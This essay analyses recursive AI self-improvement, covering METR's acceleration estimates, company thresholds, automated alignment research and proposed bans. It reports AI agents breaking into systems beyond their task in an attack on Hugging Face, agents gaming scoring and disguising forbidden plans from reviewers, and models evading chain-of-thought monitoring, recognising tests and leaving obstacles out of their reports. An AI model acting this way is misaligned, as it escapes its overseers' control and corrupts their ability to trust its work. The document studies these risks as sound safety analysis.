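METR also gave reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which are the ones AI tends to improve at fastest, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff told METR that they used AI mostly as an assistant and that it made few contributions entirely by itself. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it said it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several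 times during the review.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and promised an analysis by Anthropic within weeks.

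METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have set out to find this result.

### Why staff estimates are higher

Anthropic's staff believed that AI was helping them far more than METR's estimate suggests. In informal Slack polls, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. That was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence, since people had answered with little effort and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

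Both figures could still be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the work on a new model 12 times as fast and did not speed up the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments, the whole project would go about twice as fast.

But people can also badly misjudge their own speed. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it.

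METR (2026) repeated the trial with the much better AI tools available in late 2025. Developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less. Both results were uncertain enough to be compatible with no speed-up. METR thought the true effect could be much larger, because the trial was probably missing the developers and tasks that gained most from AI.

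In a later METR survey (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the results of the first trial and were more cautious.

OpenAI tried to get around the problem by asking 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output is proportional to headcount, staff willing to lose 40% of their team must think that agents make the remaining people at least 1.67 times as productive. That figure is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls. The question makes people consider what they would lose, but the trade was hypothetical,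 and the answers still depend on how much they think agents help.

A controlled experiment would be much better evidence. METR would like to compare the same researchers with and without AI. The Decoder reports that this would be hard to organise but extremely informative. Such an experiment may also be getting harder to run as the tools improve. In another OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Few of them are likely to volunteer for months of work without AI, and their employer would have to accept slower research while it measured how much the agents help.

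## The case for building it and the case against

Many of the people who work on recursive self-improvement think it could go disastrously wrong, and some have explained publicly why they work on it anyway. The fullest explanation is Clune's essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He writes that the benefits probably outweigh the risks and that self-improving methods can make AI safer. He also argues that humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so careful people should take part. His start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, gives him a financial interest in defending the work, although he was working on the subject years before the company existed.

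### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

Clune expects superintelligence to make it possible to cure all diseases, create great abundance and give everyone a nearly free personal education. He concludes that the benefits "are more likely to outweigh the risks", but he does not estimate the chance of catastrophe. His conclusion would also fit a 60% chance of abundance and a 40% chance of extinction.

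If superintelligence would be good on balance, that is a reason to build it eventually, but companies also have to decide how fast to go. About 60 million people die each year, so even if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to no more than about 60 million additional deaths. More than 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save over 80 million lives on average, without counting future generations. By this measure, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

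Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% would therefore have no reason to wait, while someone who puts it at 10% might have a strong reason if the extra year made AI safer. Nobody knows how much a year of safety research would achieve.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he described a version of Clune's second argument among its staff. He had spent three years doing pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly.

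Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that the staff do believe AI could kill everyone, as Coxon had said. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from RSI.

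Neither man showed how he arrived at his view of the risk, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) noted that no AI company had announced a working version of RSI. But marketing is an unlikely explanation for Coxon's warning, because he left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and so no longer profits if talk of powerful AI raises Anthropic's value.

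Hubinger's reply also weakens Clune's argument. Clune wants people who care about safety to work on the technology. Hubinger is one of them, and he works at a company that says it takes the danger seriously, but he reports that the company doesn't yet know how to make superintelligence safe. Careful people can improve the outcome only if they find a method that works, or are willing and able to stop if they don't.

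Calling recursive self-improvement (RSI) inevitable leaves open when it will arrive. Several companies are now trying to build self-improving AI, so it is plausible that someone will eventually succeed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* mentions Inherent, a start-up founded by former DeepMind researchers, which raised US$50 million. But that buys very little computing power by the standards of the leading companies. If those companies waited, RSI might arrive years later, and the extra years could matter a great deal.

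Jack Clark wrote in Import AI in May that he "reluctantly" saw a 60% or greater chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028, and that he wasn't sure society was ready. His forecast assumes that companies keep going, so it can't also be their reason for doing so.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that the company directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Each company treats its rivals' pace as outside its control, although its own pace helps drive theirs.

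### When it pays to hold back

Conitzer, a game theorist, tests this reasoning with a simple model in his November 2026 paper. Two players each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of *r* to both players. In one version, a second RSI process adds as much damage as the first. In the other, it adds none, because RSI either destroys everything or is harmless, whoever starts it. The table shows what one player gets in four cases.

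| Does a second process add damage? | *r* | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.25 | Build 0.5, hold back −0.25 | Build 0.75, hold back 0 | Both build and both gain |
| Yes | 0.75 | Build −0.5, hold back −0.75 | Build 0.25, hold back 0 | Both build and both lose |
| Yes | 1.5 | Build −2, hold back −1.5 | Build −0.5, hold back 0 | Neither builds |
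| No | 1.5 | Build −0.5, hold back −1.5 | Build −0.5, hold back 0 | Each does best to copy the other |

The case where *r* is 0.75 is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built. People often describe the race to RSI this way, but when each builder's damage adds to the other's, the description fits only if *r* is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both players gain if both build, and above 1, building hurts the builder even if the rival builds too.

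Conitzer thinks "they will do it anyway" sounds closest to the last row. He compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well, because the house will burn down or survive regardless. But neither would light candles if the other didn't. Neither has to make a sacrifice to reach the better outcome, and each only needs good reason to believe the other is holding back. He suggests the neighbours could end up in the worse situation out of habit, because they had always lit tiny candles before large ones came along.

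The truth is probably somewhere between his two versions. If a second process adds a fraction *s* of the first one's damage, joining a rival who has already started makes sense only when *s* × *r* is less than 1. With *r* = 3 and *s* = 0.5, the product is 1.5, so a company would do better to hold back even if it were certain its rival would go ahead.

This model leaves out the best part of Clune's argument, that a careful company might reduce the total danger by getting there first or by inventing safety methods that its rivals adopt. It also leaves out the opposite effect, that one more serious competitor gives everyone else a reason to hurry. Which effect is larger depends on the company, and nobody has measured either.

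There is some evidence that the leading companies could agree to wait. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist were among those who signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It said that industry and governments might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, and warned of intense competitive pressure on companies, according to *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* on the Greek news site Insider.gr. So some of the people who would have to take part in an agreement said they might want one. Coxon was optimistic about a deal between American companies, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. He was less confident about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

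"Someone will build it anyway" is therefore a fairly good reason for one researcher to work on safety at a company, because the company would easily replace anyone who refused. It is a much weaker reason for a leading company to go fast, since its decisions help determine how soon RSI arrives. It is weakest for a company that could persuade its rivals to wait but hasn't tried.

### Pachocki's case for pacing

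Pachocki argues for speed because he expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and bargain with, trick or blackmail people. He thinks only powerful aligned AI could defend against them in real time.

The argument is reasonable if other developers are about to build such agents whatever OpenAI does. But OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so training smarter models quickly can increase the danger as well as strengthen the defence. Pachocki also writes that there is a "narrow window" in which to secure critical systems with the best models available. That work doesn't have to wait for smarter models.

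His reasons for caution are more specific. One way to align a model is to reward good behaviour during training, but the model may not behave well in situations that training didn't cover. During the Hugging Face attack, he writes, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems outside their task. Another way is to train the model on text that encourages good values. If the company then trains it heavily on very difficult tasks, the model can learn to reinterpret those values to justify whatever achieves the goal.

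OpenAI checks both methods mainly by monitoring the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. The company tries not to reward or punish this text in training, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve more problems without writing any of it down.

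In the section "Pacing RSI", he says that greatly accelerating AI research is probably not the right choice for researchers collectively, especially in the short term. He proposes strengthening alignment and monitoring alongside AI while keeping people involved, and coordinating to slow down when confidence in these measures falls short. He wants governments or outside auditors to enforce common safety standards. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

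OpenAI still chooses its research direction. Pachocki writes that the company could make its models better at mathematical research, but prioritizes RSI and automated alignment research because they are more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, takes this as an admission that progress can be steered and so far has been steered largely towards RSI. If companies can choose RSI over mathematics, they could presumably also give RSI a lower priority.

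### Can AI do the safety research?

Another reason for developers to automate research is that AI could also work on safety. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, "Today's alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers." Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help build their successors could help alignment researchers in the same way. Clune points to his own work on programs that automatically search AI models for surprising abilities and failures so developers can correct them.

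*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the idea on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), reward hacking and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The copies then shared their results and tried again.

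Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined results from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks, and another AI checked the code for use of test data or copying from a stronger model.

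Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with people is less clear. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the AI closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that the AI's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's winning method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of three points, the top score would be about eight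 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent tried to exploit the same randomness by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but the monitor relied partly on reading the agents' reasoning, the check Pachocki says is weakening.

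The experiment closest to RSI had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also used Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, to improve its solutions. The 65% comes from the same audit, so the audit wasn't an independent test here, as it had been in the main experiments.

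All this work depended on existing tests for well-known faults, and new or very rare failures have no such test for an agent to work on. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". They did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

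Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why the rest of alignment may be harder to automate. They consider a plan in which one generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. This plan requires judgements with no clear test, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. Companies can't check such a judgement by deploying a dangerous model to see what happens.

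They argue that the evidence could be badly wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as putting "scheming" in the name of a test file that the model being tested can read.

Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong whenever it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions.

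Conitzer goes further and calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does it would be the last alignment work people did. If that AI had the wrong aims, its research would serve those aims. He thinks some automated safety research would be better than none if RSI went ahead, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". His objection doesn't apply to using AI as Chen and colleagues did, with people choosing the tests and checking the results.

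### How a flaw could pass from one model to the next

A flaw can grow from one model to the next without any model intending harm. Suppose a model has learned to report success a little too readily. Its developers use it to write the graders for the next model's training, and those graders accept confident claims without enough proof. The next model is rewarded for such claims, so it learns the habit more strongly. It then helps judge whether its own successor is safe.

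People could catch the flaw by reading the graders, but they have less time for each one as work speeds up. A team that can carefully review 100 changes a week covers half of 200 changes but only 5% of 2,000. If 20 of those 2,000 changes contain a serious flaw, a random check will find one of them on average. The team could have AI reviewers read the rest, but a reviewer with similar training may overlook the same flaws. People may also defer to an AI that explains why a change is safe. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after software has labelled the defendant "high-risk".

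Safety tests may fall behind as well. In the August study, a training run took half an hour, so an agent could do at most 96 in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and an agent that needs two days for each run could try only one idea in the same time. They expect capabilities to progress faster because feedback is easier to get.

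*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. It points out that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has become inadequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary, and that a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

### What happens over ten generations

A small risk at each step can become a large one. If every generation preserves the intended aims with a probability of 0.95, and failures are independent, the chance that ten generations all preserve them is

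0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To keep that chance at 90%, each generation would have to succeed about 99% of the time. Nobody has measured the real probability, and a model's aims can be partly preserved, so the calculation shows only how the risk adds up.

Failures are unlikely to be independent, and the dependence could raise or lower the chance of success. If each generation has a 5% chance of failing overall, the chance that all ten succeed can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if every failure would come from the same hidden mistake, such as a faulty training method that the company uses every time, because then either all ten generations fail or none does. It is 50% if no two failures ever occur together, because the ten 5% chances of failure add up. Slow drift could push the result below the 60% that independent failures would give, since each generation might pass while using up some of the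 margin that the next one needs.

The 5% chance of failure could also change from one generation to the next. If it rose by one percentage point each time, because review got thinner and tests fell further behind, the chance of ten successes would drop to 37%. If better safety research halved the chance of failure each time, the chance of ten successes would rise to 90%. People could discover a failure and return to an earlier model. If they caught and repaired half of the failures before the next generation, the intended aims would survive ten generations about 78% of the time.

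If there is a shared cause, 95% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a mistake that affects every generation could also affect the tests and the AI reviewers, and might go unnoticed. If several companies used the same method, their models could all fail together.

### Learning about the danger by going ahead

Staff at OpenAI have defended measuring these risks as the work proceeds. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog, originally said that the company researches how to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI). A reader was dismayed that a safety team would present this as a settled plan. He had hoped the team would first try to find out whether anyone could build RSI safely, and argue against building it if not.

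An OpenAI safety researcher replied that there were two questions: whether the company's present path looks safe so far, and whether any version of RSI could be safe. The researcher thought studying the present path was the best way to gather evidence on both, because researchers could measure problems, try to fix them and publish the results if the fixes failed. The researcher conceded that this was riskier than settling the question beforehand, but thought it more practical. OpenAI then added "safely" to the post and stated in a footnote that such research could help the whole field decide whether to slow down.

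The researcher is right that a measured failure is more persuasive than an abstract argument, and nobody has a method for proving in advance that every form of RSI is dangerous. But success is much weaker evidence than failure. If each generation had a 20% chance of a serious failure, five generations in a row would still pass without one about a third of the time. The approach also works only if the first serious failure is visible and people can still undo it. A company that follows it should say beforehand which results would make it stop. Capability thresholds are meant to serve this purpose.

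It is also hard to know what to measure. At an event for AI safety researchers in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI. Everyone in the group was already sceptical about RSI, so its views are not representative. The conditions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to understanding how to align much more advanced AI, and even to ensuring that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

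He thinks the list varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. RSI might produce a far stronger version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems but stays mostly within computers. It might produce AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. Or it might produce AI whose understanding of the world is as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's. Better computer security would help a great deal in the first case. In the third, people could not give useful guidance even if the AI asked for it, so keeping them involved would not make the process safe.

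## What public endorsement changes

A company that plans to pursue RSI also has to decide how much to say about it. Rivals, investors, employees and governments can act on a public statement before anyone knows whether it is true. There is good evidence that such statements alert politicians, and that companies use RSI to attract investors. There is much weaker evidence that the statements make rivals hurry or make speed the norm among staff.

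### Rivals and governments

Conitzer's model of two players shows how a rival's announcement could change a company's decision. In the case he compared to a flammable house, building is worth −0.5 to the company, and holding back is worth −1.5 if the rival builds and 0 otherwise. If the rival builds with probability *p*, holding back is worth −1.5 × *p* on average, so building is better once *p* exceeds one third. A boast that raises the company's estimate of *p* from 30% to 40% would lead it to build, and a believable promise to wait could reverse that decision.

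Nobody has measured how much real companies change their plans because of what their rivals say. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei says he thinks a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and so induces others to race. Both men are writing mainly about what Anthropic builds. Rivals can already see released models, hiring and chip orders, so any additional effect of what companies say is conjecture.

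When Democrats called for emergency legislation in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that "we will lose the race to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). He was responding to warnings about AI, so warnings can prompt talk of a race just as boasting can. But he was arguing against new rules, and his remark doesn't show that any government sped up its own AI work because of what a company said about RSI.

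### Investors and the charge of hype

Anthropic described RSI to investors as a commercial advantage. In a video for its share sale, which Willison transcribed in November, the company said it looks for "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train the same model with less computing power. Two fourfold multipliers together cut 100 units of computing to about six. Anthropic expected these discoveries to come faster "as we approach recursive self-improvement", when "Claude will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself".

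About three weeks later, Amodei called full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because Claude could find efficiency gains by itself while people still decided whether to train the next model. But the video encourages investors to value an accelerating process that Amodei wants Congress to slow.

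Anthropic's prospectus was more cautious, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical TechTrenches blog post. In the document, filed on 26 October, Anthropic listed the risk that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. Anthropic also disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. In his essay a month later, Amodei presented a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, as a voluntary safety measure.

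The post accuses Anthropic of an old routine in which a company calls its product terrifyingly powerful and asks for regulation. It points out that no outsider saw the original training date or can check when training starts, and that Anthropic released new models ten days before its shares began trading. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

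It is hard to tell how much investors pay for claims about RSI. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale, and Google DeepMind's Sekhon had already called RSI part of the case for Google's spending, but buyers also had revenue and existing products to consider. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. According to TechTrenches, the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it, so the rise may not be evidence that investors reward more than speed.

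A claim can be true even if the company making it profits from it. METR's review supports the claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so the charge of hype is weak in that case. The charge is stronger against forecasts of what Claude will do "entirely by itself", because investors have only the company's word for them.

### Staff

Amodei inadvertently supplies the best evidence that public positions affect norms inside companies. He tells recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

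If this works for caution, a company that celebrates RSI could likewise attract people who want to build it quickly, and its rivals would notice what those recruits liked. This extrapolates from one executive's account, though, and Mowshowitz suspects some candidates praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in.

Some staff evidently object to how fast their employers are moving. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that many engineers and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic supported his proposal to ban RSI, and that he was about to meet 10 to 15 employees of the two companies, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. People who agree to meet a congressman about a ban are not a random sample of staff, but they show that employees don't all agree with their company's official statements.

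### A warning the public would otherwise lack

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He said RSI was starting to happen across the industry and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

Within a day or so, Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI. Another California Democrat, Ted Lieu, wanted Johnson to recall the House to pass safeguards because, he said, several AI companies had now conceded that what they were building was not safe. The companies' admission was useful to him because nobody could dismiss it as the opinion of an uninformed outsider.

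Other events also contributed to the politicians' response. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Coxon had resigned four days before the essay appeared. Still, the politicians were responding to what Amodei had written about a process they could not observe. If companies kept their progress on RSI secret, rivals might feel less pressure, but legislators would lose this kind of warning.

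A warning helps a regulator more when it contains something to check, which Altman's remark that "we are now, like, in the singularity" does not. A company's announcement that a model has crossed a published capability threshold gives the regulator a definition, a set of tests and a promise.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if its impact "is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", measured "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". OpenAI must then meet its High standard for security controls, which are meant to stop outsiders from stealing the model. As with a High rating in any category, it must also report on its safeguards against misaligned behaviour.

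OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", and either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI o1 to OpenAI o3, in one fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

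The lagging indicator would be slow to trigger. If "several months" means three, a company progressing at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of progress before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. A company that sustained four times the 2024 pace would never cross it.

Charbel-Raphaël, who writes about AI safety on LessWrong, makes this objection and others in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. He argues that both indicators come too late, since even the leading one requires an AI that already does research better than the best people. He also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement" or say how many months count as several. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the line has been crossed. In its documentation for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside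 group had evaluated.

He would instead halt development when an independent body judges that a model's time horizon has passed two months by METR's measure. That threshold would be earlier and clearer, but the evaluators would need tasks that take skilled people about two months, and such tasks are expensive to create and slow to run.

The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. The same requirement applies to cybersecurity. In an update on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described how it was preparing to release a model that had reached Critical in that category, and it has since released another. A Critical rating for self-improvement might therefore lead to a short pause and a new set of safeguards.

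### The first model rated High

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally with a High rating for self-improvement. A model used only inside the company may have reached that level earlier. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released with Astra, was not rated High.

OpenAI used five tests, which Mowshowitz describes in his review of the documentation. The model had to work out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster kernels for an OpenAI chip, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and build models for machine-learning competitions.

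Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting the result. The model had made a huge jump on the task of speeding up training, which he took as a sign of how quickly AI can go from being little help to being very helpful. He didn't think the five tests gave a great picture by themselves, but considered them good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model. As part of that experience, nearly all the researchers OpenAI surveyed preferred its latest internal model to a mid-career engineer, which is close to the comparison that defines the High threshold.

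He was less impressed by the safeguards. He called them "not nothing" but did not expect them to be enough when it mattered most. OpenAI worries that a model doing research could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. This could look like ordinary work and make later models less safe. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading checks on its chain of thought.

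These findings give reason to doubt the thresholds as well as the safeguards. If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, its score may not reflect what it can do, and OpenAI could rate it too low. Mowshowitz suspects something like this happened in the model's biology tests but has no proof.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind look for

Charbel-Raphaël points out that Anthropic has used a threshold of a twofold speed-up, while OpenAI's is fivefold. METR's central estimates imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, with a range that extends above two, so Anthropic is close to the twofold threshold, and possibly past it, but far from the fivefold one. This comparison is rough because OpenAI measures from the pace of 2024, while METR used a baseline that runs to October 2025.

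Google DeepMind's finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration is harder to compare with these thresholds because a reader can't tell whether a 1.5-times speed-up would have counted as significant.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that applies whether or not RSI has begun. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The company still has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work.

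### How a loose definition weakens a rule

Khanna described the AI he wants to ban as "AI that can train itself" and said it does not exist yet. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had said that RSI was starting to happen. They could both be right, because Khanna meant AI that no longer needs people and Amodei meant a process in which people still take part, but a law has to use one meaning.

Read literally, "AI that can train itself" could already cover SelfWrite, a small experiment in which a model edited its own weights. But it might not cover a large company whose agents do almost all the research while a person signs off on each step. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of 2,000 changes could approve them all in under six hours. The company could then truthfully say that a human had authorised everything, even though that person would have understood very little of it.

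Under a looser definition, a company can tell investors that RSI has begun, because its engineers use coding agents, and tell a regulator that it hasn't, because people still choose the goals. Cotra's milestones would make this harder, since they depend on how progress would change without the people. A rule could also require companies to report who proposed each major improvement and how long a person spent reviewing it.

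Khanna announced his bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, on 28 September. It would ban AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input until the federal government creates safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. If the final text keeps the "and" between those two abilities, an AI that improved itself without changing its objectives might fall outside the ban. The bill would also create a new agency, place independent auditors in every leading laboratory, and make it a crime to disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system.

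As of 29 September, Khanna planned to introduce the bill but had not yet done so, as Stan (2026) reported in *Civilizational extinction risk*. Its prospects were poor because Republican leaders had ruled out AI regulation while they controlled the White House and Congress, and Johnson hoped that any safeguards would be voluntary. Khanna also supports a separate proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as a ban on superintelligence.

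He also wants a treaty with China, and has written to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to ask about their work on RSI and their off switches, and whether they would accept inspections. He acknowledged that they were unlikely to answer in full and that a treaty was unlikely soon, according to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*.

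### Pacing instead of pausing

Several company leaders signed the July statement "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the option of slowing down. Its supporters distinguish this from a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car. Pacing, he says, means keeping the brakes connected and not fitting a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour unless the driver can turn it off.

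In September Amodei turned the idea into three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study dangerous behaviour in real models. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz considers the commitment excellent but says companies have not given full access in practice, since they have trade secrets to protect.

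AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with American rules and extending them abroad later. It argues that the American rules would slow China down too, which partly answers Johnson's objection.

In his second essay, Amodei added a proposal that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successor. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The effect of the wait depends on how long each generation takes. The table shows how much longer a generation would take if a company made no useful progress on the next model during the wait.

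| Time to build one generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 1.08 times as long | 1.33 times | 1.49 times |
| 4 weeks | 1.5 times as long | 3.1 times | 4.2 times |

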